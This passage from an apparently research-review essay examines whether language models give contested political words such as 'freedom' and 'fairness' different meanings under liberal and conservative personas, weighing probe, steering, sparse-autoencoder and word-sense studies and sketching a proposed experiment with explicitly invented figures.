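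The difference can be even harder to see inside the model. Suppose the activation for "freedom" is always m(w) + s d, with no word-specific term i(w), so that it looks like one meaning plus a marker. A later layer could still combine the two parts so that only government interference counts as a loss of freedom when s = 1, but poverty counts too when s = −1. The model would then give the two sides' different verdicts on the cancelled bus, even though i(w) was zero in the layer the researchers examined.

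The probes in these experiments also used representations that cannot settle the question. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on activations at the end of a prompt that named a politician but contained no political vocabulary. Tam and Hu and colleagues used the last position of a whole tweet or statement, where the activation may reflect topic, tone and format as well as any contested words. Hofmann and colleagues used the political word itself, but they averaged its representation over everything written in a forum, so differences in topic remained.

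A much simpler program can identify a politician's party without learning what the party means by its words. *Read My Lips* (2018) trained classifiers to identify politicians' parties from the words they used in Congress. One trained on the Congress of 1995–1997 was right about 79% of the time on that Congress, but only 30% of the time on the Congress of 2007–2009. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the classifier was usually getting the parties backwards. The parties had surely not swapped the meanings of political words in twelve years, but control of Congress had passed from Republicans to Democrats. The classifier had probably learned how majorities and minorities talk.

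Researchers could estimate i(w) more directly by placing the same sentence after two introductions, one identifying the speaker as a Republican and the other as a Democrat. They would record the activation at "freedom" in both versions and subtract one from the other, then do the same for "water" and many other ordinary words. Because the sentences are identical, the speakers' choice of topic could not explain a difference. If "freedom" and "water" shift in the same way, the shift probably just encodes the speaker's party. If "freedom" also shifts in a direction of its own, the party label has changed something particular to that word, which could be its meaning or only the attitude the model predicts the speaker will have.

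## The case that a political viewpoint rearranges what words mean inside a model

A model can combine a fixed meaning of "freedom" with the speaker's political side only if the word has a fixed meaning. It may not have one, because a word's meaning may consist mostly of its connections to other words. In that case, a model that adopts a conservative viewpoint could connect "freedom" more closely to low taxes and less closely to public health care, which would change the word's meaning.

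This is conceptual role semantics applied to language models. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) illustrates it with the term "postage stamp". We can imagine stamps that are made of glass, are larger than a house or exist only online, so no list of physical features defines the term. Roughly, people call something a postage stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery, and it shifts when they do. For example, when credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

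Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out what a word means inside it. They give "justice" as an example of a word that has meaning although it names nothing we can point at, which makes their approach attractive for contested words. The approach also allows for cases between one shared meaning and two separate ones, because the connections between states can shift slightly or a great deal. But, like the claim that typical uses are part of a word's meaning, it needs some way to decide which connections count as part of the meaning.

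### A separate model for each party

An early way to give a language model a political viewpoint was to train it on one side's writing. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) did this in *COMMUNITYLM* with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They classed American Twitter users as Republican if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, and as Democratic if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. They then trained one copy of GPT-2 further on 4.8 million Republican tweets and another on the same number of Democratic tweets, all posted before mid-April 2020.

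When the Democratic copy completed "Dr. Fauci is a", its most likely next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican copy's most likely words were "liar" (3.0%) and "joke" (2.7%), with "hero" third at 2.1%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the two copies on 30 people and groups from a national survey of voters, including Joe Biden, labor unions and capitalists. Each copy wrote 1,000 completions of prompts such as "Joe Biden is the", and a separate program scored how positive they were. The copy with the higher average score predicted which party would like that person or group more. With the best prompt, this prediction was right 97% of the time. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right 70% of the time. Averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mentioned the same names was right 93% of the time, so the language models added only a little. About two-thirds of the tweets they wrote with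 the best prompt were already in their training data.

The test measures attitude. In the survey, Republicans gave capitalists an average rating of 61 out of 100 and Democrats gave them 47, but the two groups could still agree about who the capitalists are.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a single copy of GPT-2 on both sides' tweets and began each prompt with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". It was right only 38% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt, which was worse than GPT-2 without any tweets (72% to 77%). They suspect that the two sides' opposite feelings cancelled out. The lack of party labels on the tweets may also have mattered, because it gave the model little opportunity to associate Republicans' tweets with the words "As a Republican". GPT-3 Curie, a larger model with no special training on tweets, scored as high as 93% with the same introductions.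 It had apparently learned both parties' attitudes from general text and could switch between them when a prompt named one.

### Changing a word's relations through context

There is evidence that context can rearrange a model's concepts, although a model could switch attitudes without doing this. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by stepping from neighbour to neighbour, without telling it about the grid. As the list grew, the model's activations for the words came to form the same grid. In another version, the words lay on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The activations for these two words were close together in an early layer, as we would expect from their ordinary meanings, but far apart in a later one.

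When Park and colleagues scrambled the days of the week in the same way, the usual circle from Monday to Sunday remained the strongest pattern in the activations, and the new order appeared in weaker dimensions. A model learns so many associations for "freedom" in training that a short prompt may likewise add to them without replacing them.

A new arrangement of activations may also have no effect on what a model does. On a similar task, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models had trouble using such arrangements to predict the next word. *Context Is King* (2026) found that models did use the new relations when they were stated as a rule. An experiment on political viewpoints therefore needs to measure behaviour as well as activations.

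### Measuring relations with semantic axes

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, they built a semantic axis inside a language model from ten pairs of opposites and measured where the 360 words fell along it. These positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from a little over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

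When people's ratings on two scales were correlated, the model's axes for those scales tended to point in similar directions.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether the angles between axes affect what a model writes. When they steered "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, the model also became more likely to call a piano soft. They call this a *spillover*, and it was larger between axes with higher cosine similarity. They added the steering vector only where the word "piano" occurred in the prompt, so it could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented pianos.

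The survey gives a single average for all Americans, which hides any political divide. An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), examined the fixed vectors that models assign to words before any processing. It excluded the liberal–conservative scale because people's ratings on it varied too much, and it ended by suggesting that the words earlier in a text might rearrange the relations between concepts.

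### The same model as a liberal and as a conservative

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested this with persona prompts. They put one of four system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) in front of the same questions:

- "Respond as an American liberal Democrat."
- "Respond as an American conservative Republican."
- "Respond as a helpful AI assistant."
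- no instruction at all

The study started with the 10,000 most common English words and removed words such as "the" and those needed to build axes, which left 9,493. It put each word into five short prompts, such as "What does '...' mean to you?" and "Tell me your associations with '...'." Under each of four system prompts, it averaged the activations at the last position of these five prompts, which gave each word four vectors. The main results come from layer 24 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

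They built 33 semantic axes separately under each system prompt:

a(f, c) = (1/10) Σ [h_c(positive word) − h_c(negative word)]

Here f is the axis (such as good–bad), c is the system prompt, and h_c is a word's vector under that prompt. The sum runs over ten pairs of opposites. A word's position on an axis is the cosine similarity between its vector and the axis. The relation between two concepts, such as "liberal" and "good", is the cosine similarity between their axes.

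For each system prompt, they checked whether words nearer the liberal end of the liberal–conservative axis were also nearer the good end of the good–bad axis:

| System prompt | Correlation | Which political end goes with "good" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | neither |
| Helpful assistant | 0.21 | liberal, weakly |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 | liberal |
| Conservative Republican | 0.79 | conservative |

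The angles between the axes changed in the same way. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "us" (as opposed to "them") and 0.39 with "good". Under the conservative persona, the figures were −0.48 and −0.47. Without a system prompt, both were close to zero.

Other concepts shifted less, but in ways familiar from American politics. The liberal persona linked "collective" (as opposed to "individual") with "successful" (0.38), "strong" (0.35), "us" (0.34) and "good" (0.29). Under the conservative persona, all four figures were between 0.02 and 0.07, so it barely linked either the collective or the individual with approval. It did link "hard" (as opposed to "soft") with "good" (0.29), and linked "hard" with "strong" more closely than the liberal persona did (0.55 against 0.26). It also linked "masculine" weakly with "strong" and "good", while the liberal persona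 linked "feminine" weakly with "us".

These changes are hard to explain with the simplest version of the marker view, in which a model adds the same vector d for a Republican speaker to every word. An axis is a difference between words, so anything that the model adds to all of them cancels out. With the earlier formula, h(w, s) = m(w) + s d + s i(w), an axis becomes

a = average of [m(pos) − m(neg)] + s × average of [i(pos) − i(neg)]

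where pos and neg are the two words in a pair of opposites. The marker d has disappeared. If i(w) were zero for every word, the axes would be identical under the two personas, and so would the angles between them. The angles changed, so the personas must alter at least some words in ways of their own. This is the most direct evidence so far that i(w) is not zero, although it doesn't show whether i(w) contains meaning or attitude.

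### Agreement with other models and with partisan text

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 70B version of Llama 3.1 and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, making eight models in all. For each of the 528 possible pairs of the 33 axes, they subtracted the cosine similarity under the conservative persona from the one under the liberal persona. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, the average correlation between two models' lists of differences was 0.84. There was little agreement in early layers, and the political pattern formed around the halfway point.

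To test whether the personas resemble real partisans, they also trained word2vec embeddings on 69 million words and pieces of words from each side, drawn from news sites, podcasts and campaign emails. The liberal news sources included HuffPost and The Washington Post, and the conservative ones included Breitbart and Fox News. They built the same 33 axes in both embeddings and calculated the same 528 differences. On average, these correlated at 0.64 with the differences between a language model's two personas. This is good evidence that a one-sentence instruction draws on something the model learned about how each side writes. The correlation may be slightly too high, because they chose the embedding settings after comparing several options.

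It is less clear how much the two correlations depend on the liberal–conservative axis, which is in 32 of the 528 pairs and changes far more than any other axis. If all 32 differences were 0.4 in both models being compared, and the other 496 were random, unrelated between the models, and averaged 0.08 in size, the average size over all 528 would be about 0.099. Kozlowski and colleagues found that same average for Llama 3.1 8B. The two lists of differences would then have a correlation of about 0.49, even though the models agreed only on which political side is good. The published correlation of 0.84 between models is well above that, so different models probably do agree about other concepts. The correlation of 0.64 with partisan text is above it by a smaller margin. Kozlowski and colleagues don't report either correlation without the liberal–conservative axis.

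### Testing for spillovers

To find out whether the new angles affect a model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues adapted the spillover test. They asked the model whether it associated a word more with one of two opposites, such as "good" or "bad", and measured its preference:

L = log P(good) − log P(bad)

Then they steered it along a different axis, such as soft–hard, and measured L again. For every axis, the step was a third of the length of the activation. They did this for 1,000 words and all 1,056 (33 × 32) pairs of axes, one to steer along and one to rate on, under both political personas and as a helpful assistant.

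If the angles matter, a persona's spillovers should follow its own angles better than another persona's. The correlations between the angles and the spillovers were:

| Source of the angles | Spillovers as a liberal | Spillovers as a conservative |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own angles predicted the effects of steering best, but the opposite persona's angles still predicted a good deal, because the two personas share most of their relations between concepts. A more sensitive comparison, limited to the differences between the personas, showed that these differences affect steering. When two axes were closer together under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one axis usually had a larger effect on the other under the liberal persona (correlation 0.69).

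The persona experiment is less convincing as evidence about the meanings of words. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the model at the word it was rating, while the persona experiment steered it at the end of the prompt, just before it answered. A vector added there can push the answer towards "good" directly, without changing how the model represents the word in the question.

### Probes trained without a persona

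If a viewpoint changes how concepts relate, a probe trained on a model without a persona may measure something different once the model adopts one. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial material, such as a correct and an incorrect description of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Without a system prompt, the truth probes correctly classified about 94% to 99% of new statements of this kind, and the morality probes about 99%. The probes remained accurate under both political personas, except that one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

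On controversial material, the same probes gave different readings for different personas. For factual claims that liberals usually endorse, the median probability of "true" fell well below 50% under the conservative persona, although the probes had classified most of these claims as true without a system prompt. For actions that conservatives usually defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe. A probe can therefore be valid for ordinary statements under every persona even though its readings on political statements depend on the persona's viewpoint.

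The probes' directions stayed fixed, so the model's activations for the statements must have changed. But the statements may still have the same meaning, since a conservative and a liberal can understand the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in 2020 in the same way and disagree about whether it did. The probes may be detecting what the persona would say is true.

### Feelings about the parties

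The largest change in the experiment was in how the model evaluated liberals and conservatives. Kozlowski and colleagues say this is the most easily anticipated difference between the personas. A model playing a Democrat would be expected to speak well of liberals even if "liberal" referred to the same people for every persona.

The correlations of 0.75 and 0.79 are also less sweeping than they look. They cover 9,493 words, but the words themselves need not have changed. Suppose each word has two unrelated numbers, one for how liberal it is and one for how good it is, and that words vary 2.7 times as much in the second as in the first. Without a persona, the liberal–conservative axis uses only the first number, so the correlation between the two axes is zero. Under the liberal persona, the few words that define the axis become more favourable or less so, and it tilts until its cosine similarity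 with "good" is 0.39, as in the experiment. A word's position on the tilted axis is now 0.92 times its first number plus 0.39 times its second. The correlation with goodness becomes

(0.39 × 2.7) / √(0.92² + (0.39 × 2.7)²) ≈ 0.75

which is the published figure, although none of the words being measured has moved. The real activations have thousands of dimensions and the words' vectors did change between personas, but the correlation doesn't tell us how much of the effect came from the words and how much from the axis.

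A preference for one's own side could also explain part of the other changes. "Successful", "strong", "us" and "good" all have positive connotations, so the liberal persona's result for "collective" may reflect only approval of collective things. The closer connection between "hard" and "strong" under the conservative persona looks more like a change in how two descriptive concepts relate, though people generally admire strength too. Removing the good–bad component from every axis before comparing the angles would show how much of the rearrangement is not due to approval.

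### Shared relations

Most relations barely changed between the two personas. Under both, "lawyer" stayed close to "attorney", and the kind–cruel contrast stayed close to the good–bad contrast. Kozlowski and colleagues analysed differences between the personas because the two sets of relations were so alike overall.

Someone who thinks contested words have one meaning can say that the stable relations are the meaning and the rest is opinion. The two economists with opposite attitudes to capitalism, for example, differ only in how they connect capitalism with good. If the personas differ only in this way, it would be misleading to say they have different concepts of capitalism.

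A defender of the relational view could answer that a few connections may matter more than the rest. If one persona connects fairness to need and the other connects it to effort, they will disagree about who should get a pay rise, however many other connections they share. This is a good reply in principle, but the experiment didn't measure such connections.

### Playing a role

The model rearranged its concepts after being told to respond as a liberal or a conservative, so it may have been producing a stereotype. Reddit comments provide a rough human comparison. Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025), in *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company*, trained embeddings on comments by more than a million users and correlated words' positions on a partisan axis and a moral–immoral axis. On forums dominated by their own side, the correlation between a word's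 association with that side and its morality was 0.24 for left-wing users and 0.40 for right-wing users. The correlations for the model's personas were much higher, at 0.75 and 0.79, but the two experiments used different axes and different kinds of vectors, so the gap could partly reflect the methods.

Models' answers to surveys also suggest that they exaggerate party differences. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the age, race, education, party and other details of real respondents and asked them the same questions. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Real people often form opinions one issue at a time, whereas the personas mostly followed the party line. In a simulated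 social network, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that every Democratic persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona described Democrats the same way.

Exaggeration would affect the size of the changes more than their direction, and the match with partisan text suggests that the direction is broadly right. A more serious concern is that the rearrangement may happen only when a model role-plays, and not when it processes text written by a Republican.

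In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell factual from false answers in Gemma 3 27B and followed its readings through prepared conversations. In one script, two AI systems argued about whether they were conscious. As the model took each side in turn, the probe's readings for answers about consciousness swung back and forth. The readings changed much less in other conversations, where the model appeared to have written a science-fiction story at a user's request. By analogy, a model that reads a conservative's speech might rearrange its concepts less than one that has to speak as a conservative. The persona experiment would be worth repeating with real speeches in place of the instructions, since the contested question is what models learn from both sides' text.

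### The end of the prompt

The vectors in the persona experiment come from the last position of a prompt about a word, such as the end of "What does 'taxes' mean to you?", where the model is about to begin its answer. The vector for "taxes" under the conservative persona could therefore represent the start of a conservative's reply, including a complaint about taxes. The model might use the same concept of taxes to compose its reply under both personas.

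Kozlowski and colleagues partly checked this by averaging the activations over the whole prompt, excluding the system prompt. The differences between the personas followed nearly the same pattern (correlation 0.95) but were about half as large (0.048 versus 0.099 on average). This suggests that the end of the prompt magnifies the effect, though the average still includes that position. Measuring activations at the word "taxes" itself would be a better test. The system prompt comes before the word, so the persona could already influence how the model represents it there.

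### Fairness, freedom and capitalism

Kozlowski and colleagues report no separate result for "freedom", "fairness" or "capitalism". One of their morality probes includes "fair" and "just". It combines the vectors of eight approving words, among them "moral" and "honorable", and contrasts them with words such as "unfair" and "wicked". The probe's readings on controversial actions changed with the persona. But training set each word's weight, and the published results don't show whether "fair" contributed anything.

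The method could easily be applied to contested words, since the survey behind it had scales for free–unfree and equal–unequal. The shift on the collective–individual scale is a reason to expect a difference in these words too, because disputes about fairness are often about what individuals have earned and what a community owes its members. A researcher could measure whether "fairness" lies closer to "equal" under the liberal persona and closer to "deserved" under the conservative one, after allowing for how favourable each word has become. If it does, the two personas would differ in the way Haidt says American liberals and conservatives do.

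## Whether partisan uses form distinct senses or shades of one

Suppose researchers found "fairness" closer to "equal" when a model plays a liberal and closer to "deserved" when it plays a conservative. The model might have two senses of the word, as it does for "bank", or a single sense that leans slightly towards one side or the other. The four views differ on which is more likely and on three points that researchers can measure.

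A Democrat's speech and a Republican's speech about the same gun bill will produce different activations at almost every word. If "freedom" has partisan senses, the activations at that word should differ by more than those at "government" or "people" in the same sentences. If the model represents only the topic, the speaker's attitude or the speaker's party, "freedom" shouldn't stand out much.

The views also disagree about whether the uses fall into groups. Nearly every use of "bank" concerns either money or a river. On the relational view, uses of "freedom" would instead spread over a continuous range, with many in the middle.

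A model could represent Republican and Democratic uses of "freedom" differently without relying on the difference when it writes. If it does rely on the difference, changing the activation at "freedom" should change whether it then describes the passengers of the cancelled bus as less free.

### What a clear case looks like

*Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability* (McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk, 2016) describes a range from clear ambiguity to vagueness. "Crane" is clearly ambiguous because it can mean a bird or a lifting machine. "Aunt" is vague because it covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, and listeners rarely need to know which. "Paint" lies in between, because painting a picture, a room and a mural are different activities but have no sharp boundaries between them.

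If "freedom" is like "crane", which has separate senses for the bird and the machine, each party could have its own sense of the word. If it is like "aunt", which has one sense covering both a mother's sister and a father's sister, then ruinous medical bills and heavy taxes both limit freedom in the same sense, and a speaker who always mentions taxes means the same by the word as one who always mentions medical bills.

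BERT uses the surrounding words to separate a word's senses. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) built a vector for one sense of "right" by averaging the word's BERT activations over a few example sentences, though a single sentence usually gave a satisfactory vector. *RAW-C* (2021) found that BERT and an older model, ELMo, place two uses of a word closer together when they share a sense. Both models separated related senses about as widely as unrelated ones. Partisan senses of "freedom" would be related, so we could still expect a model to keep them well apart.

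Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through every layer of three models. They measured the cosine distance between a word's activations in two sentences, such as one about a grizzly bear and one about a woman who couldn't bear her grief. In a separate experiment, they replaced the word's activation in one sentence with its activation from the other (*activation patching*) and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next words then matched the sentence that the replacement came from.

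| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 small | Matching words after the swap | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Matching words after the swap | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Matching words after the swap | 23% | 66% | 95% |

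(The figures are for words with unrelated meanings, and the swaps are in one of the two directions.)

The distance peaked in the middle layers and then shrank, although the predictions kept diverging. Looking only at the last few layers would therefore underestimate how well the model distinguishes the senses. Words that have two related meanings, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device, followed nearly the same pattern.

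The middle-layer swaps are better evidence than the late-layer ones. A model computes its next word from the final activation at its current position, so swapping that activation must transfer the prediction, whatever the activation contains. Scott and colleagues also kept only pairs of sentences for which the model already predicted very different next words. Their results show how a model handles a difference of sense when it matters for the next word, but not how often it detects one.

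A distance well above zero between a word's activations doesn't imply a second sense. In their control, "cat" means the same in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", yet its activations in Llama's middle layers had a typical distance of 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words.

Models can also pick out which sense of a word a sentence uses when given a dictionary's list of senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, by Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), the best model was right 95.6% of the time. But a model cannot pick a partisan sense that the list leaves out, and people don't always agree on where one sense ends and the next begins. On the hardest items, three professional lexicographers had an agreement score of only 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging the finer senses into broader ones improved both their agreement and the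 models' accuracy. Some of the argument over whether "freedom" has one sense or two may be this kind of disagreement, which no fact would settle.

### Sparse autoencoders and ambiguous words

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs have different features for a word's different senses. It used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as when astronauts walk in space and someone has a space between his teeth.

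For each sentence, they recorded GPT-2 small's activation at the word and noted which SAE feature was strongest. They counted the SAE as right if two uses with the same meaning had the same strongest feature, or if two uses with different meanings had different ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

At the fourth of GPT-2's 12 layers, the SAEs were right 60% to 67% of the time. Accuracy improved as the number of features grew to about 49,000, then levelled off. Published SAEs for two other models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, scored 51% and 52%, hardly better than guessing.

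A published SAE for GPT-2 small scored 66%, and its errors were very lopsided:

| | Same strongest feature | Different strongest features |
|---|---|---|
| Word has the same meaning | 94% | 6% |
| Word has different meanings | 62% | 38% |

Finding a single strongest feature for "freedom" would therefore be weak evidence of a single sense, because this SAE usually had one strongest feature even for words with two undisputed senses. Finding two would be stronger evidence of two senses, since the strongest feature differed in 38% of pairs with different meanings and 6% of pairs with the same meaning. But the same-meaning pairs weren't chosen to contrast Democrats with Republicans, or taxes with abortion. A change of topic could well switch the strongest feature without changing the sense, as with Tam's feature for tweets about voting rights.

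Minegishi and colleagues also conclude that deeper layers and attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other words, help to distinguish meanings. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They rely on *specificity*, the share of different-meaning pairs that get different features (38% in the table). Specificity rose from about the sixth layer onwards, and it was higher for SAEs trained on the output of attention than for those trained on other parts of the same layer. But an SAE whose features fired at random would have a specificity of almost 100%, because the same feature would hardly ever come up twice. Minegishi and colleagues make this calculation themselves and warn against using specificity alone.

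The attention SAEs also scored lower on using the same feature for the same meaning, and the SAEs reproduced activations less accurately in deeper layers. Part of the rise in specificity may therefore come from less consistent features. The distances Scott and colleagues measured are better evidence that models separate senses gradually over the early and middle layers.

### A difference that is reliable and small

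Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2022), in *One Word, Two Sides*, studied whether BERT represents a word differently depending on the writer's stance, for example "mask" when the writer is for or against compulsory masks. They collected about 58,700 tweets and short arguments, each labelled as for or against one of 83 targets, such as atheism, compulsory face masks or a particular American politician.

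For each target, they randomly split the supporters' sentences into two halves, and did the same with the opponents' sentences. They compared the two supporter halves with each other, the two opponent halves with each other, and a supporter half with an opponent half twice, using different halves each time. For each comparison, they averaged BERT's activations for each word within each half, took the cosine similarity of the two averages, and averaged the similarities over the words that appeared in both halves.

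Each target has two comparisons within a side and two between sides. Pairing each within-side comparison with each between-side one gives four pairings per target, or 332 in all. The within-side comparison had the higher similarity in 99% of pairings, but the average gap was only 0.047. For scale, a target's two within-side comparisons typically differed by 0.013, as did its two between-side comparisons.

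A gap this small can come out the right way round 99% of the time because each comparison averages over many words. Suppose the gap for a single word is 0.047 on average but varies a great deal from word to word, with a standard deviation of 0.09. (The 0.09 is invented.) If the variation follows a bell curve, about 70% of words will have a gap above zero. For the average of 20 unrelated words, the standard deviation falls to

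0.09 / √20 ≈ 0.02

The average gap is now more than two standard deviations above zero, so about 99% of such averages will be positive. The difference between the sides is no larger than before, and it is still easy to miss for any one word.

The 99% is therefore good evidence that BERT encodes which side a sentence is on, but poor evidence that any particular word has two senses. The gap is also small compared with the effect of swapping two unrelated words, which lowered the similarity by 0.21 in Hoeken's Dutch experiment, although that experiment used a different version of BERT and a different layer.

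It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from the words themselves. Garí Soler and colleagues repeated the test with the ten shared words least associated with each target. Uses were still more similar within a side than across sides in 90% of pairings, although the result for the tweets alone could have been due to chance. As with "table" in Hoeken's forums, the gap for these words is unlikely to reflect a difference in sense. More likely, BERT's activation for nearly every word contains some information about the rest of the sentence, including the opinion it expresses.

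Still, the words that differed most between sides were usually nouns central to the dispute, such as "religion" in arguments about atheism, while words like "man" and "take" differed least. We would expect this if the words had partisan senses, but also under the topic-and-attitude view, because supporters and opponents of atheism bring up different aspects of religion, and sentences about one target share only a broad subject.

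### Separating what is shared from what varies

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better way to divide a difference into parts. The researchers took 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. They had GPT-4o write a version of each event that turned out well and one that turned out badly, once in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and once for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), which made 3,536 short texts.

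They ran the texts through versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. For an event s and a tone or audience u, they subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from the activation for the good one:

Δ(s, u) = h(good outcome) − h(bad outcome)

They averaged these differences over the events in a training set and scaled the average to length 1 to get a direction B for sentiment in general. Then they subtracted from each difference the part that lay along B, as Tam did with the party direction. The remainder, R, is whatever else changed between the good and bad versions.

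The average difference for each type of usage pointed nearly along B, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 across the models. Differences between single pairs of texts were much less closely aligned with B, and removing B from them left 0.833 to 0.909 of their length.

Suppose every difference is a step of length 1 along B plus a step of length 2 in a random direction that depends on the exact wording. Removing B from one difference leaves 2 / √5 ≈ 0.89 of its length. If we average 132 differences (the 33 test events in four tones), the random steps mostly cancel, and their average has a length of about 2 / √132 ≈ 0.17. The cosine between the average difference and B is about 0.985. The 0.89 and 0.985 are close to the published figures even though tone plays no part in this example, so a large remainder could come entirely from accidents of wording.

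Du and colleagues therefore checked whether the remainders contain a pattern. They took the remainder for a new event and guessed the event's tone by finding the tone whose average remainder was closest. They also tested audience. Accuracy was 11 to 36 percentage points higher for tone, and 5 to 33 points higher for audience, than the level that only 5% of runs with shuffled labels exceeded. Removing three dimensions reduced their measures of tone or audience to between 46% and 64% of the original level, while removing three random dimensions left them almost unchanged.

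In Llama, steering along the tone part could make a formal sentence casual without turning good news into bad. A blind GPT-4o judge preferred the steered text for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered texts kept the right outcome. So a model can have a sentiment direction that works for every tone and still represent good news differently in formal and casual writing. That difference doesn't mean that "good" has separate formal and casual senses.

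The same arithmetic would work for fairness, with the speaker's party in place of tone. For example, a Democrat and a Republican would each say once that a manager divided a bonus fairly and once that the manager divided it unfairly. The statements leave out how the manager divided the money, so the model has to supply its own expectation. Researchers would write such statements about many cases and compute Δ, B and R as before.

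They would need a second direction, e, to find out what R contains. It would run from descriptions of reward for effort to descriptions of equal shares, in texts that never use "fair" or "unfair". If the Democrat's R points towards equal shares and the Republican's points towards effort, the model represents the parties as applying "fair" by different standards. If both Rs are at right angles to e, any party difference in R reflects something else, such as tone.

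The size of B would also matter. If B is large and the same for both parties, while R differs along e, the model has something like Rawls's shared concept with two conceptions. If the average Δ for Democrats hardly resembles the average Δ for Republicans, "fair" would look much more like "bank", a word with separate senses.

There is some evidence that models can separate standards of fairness without reference to party. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) looked for the neurons that support *formal equality*, which treats all groups alike, and those that support *difference awareness*, which allows for relevant differences between groups. Formal equality used about 11% fewer neurons on average, and those neurons were more likely to be active together. American parties divide over a different pair of principles, equal shares and reward for effort, but the result makes it more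 plausible that one model can hold several conceptions of fairness and apply them in different circumstances. Such a model would need to learn which conception each party tends to favour, but it wouldn't need a separate word sense for each party.

### An experiment on "freedom"

Nobody appears to have tested all three points of disagreement in one experiment on a contested word. The comparison by Garí Soler and colleagues comes closest, but it concerns opinions on an issue rather than parties, and they didn't test whether BERT relies on the difference.

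Researchers would collect passages containing "freedom" from congressional debates, with equal numbers from each party on every bill. Each passage would need several sentences of argument before the word, since most current models cannot use what comes after it. Researchers would record the activation at "freedom" at every layer, and also at an ordinary word such as "government" in the same passages. Because the speaker, topic and tone are the same for both words, they could use the second to estimate how much of the difference between the parties is not particular to "freedom".

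They would then compare passages within each party and between the parties:

gap = average similarity within a party − similarity between parties

The researchers would compare the results with those for two other words: "bank", which has separate senses, and "aunt", which has one sense covering two kinds of relative. They would divide the sentences containing "bank" into those about rivers and those about money, and the sentences containing "aunt" into those about fathers' sisters and those about mothers' sisters. A method that finds two senses of "aunt" wrongly counts different cases as different meanings.

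The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Word | Within Democrats | Within Republicans | Between parties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank (rivers against money) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| aunt (father's against mother's sister) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| government | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| freedom | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

In this example, "freedom" differs between the parties slightly more than "government" does, but far less than "bank". Researchers could check whether the extra 0.02 is due to chance by shuffling the speakers between parties. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) proposes a similar test for comparing one group's understanding of a concept with a wider population's. Researchers could also rank "freedom" among words of similar frequency, as *Frankly Speaking* (2026) does for election terms in congressional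 newsletters. Even if the extra 0.02 proved reliable, "freedom" would still resemble "aunt" more than "bank".

### One group or two

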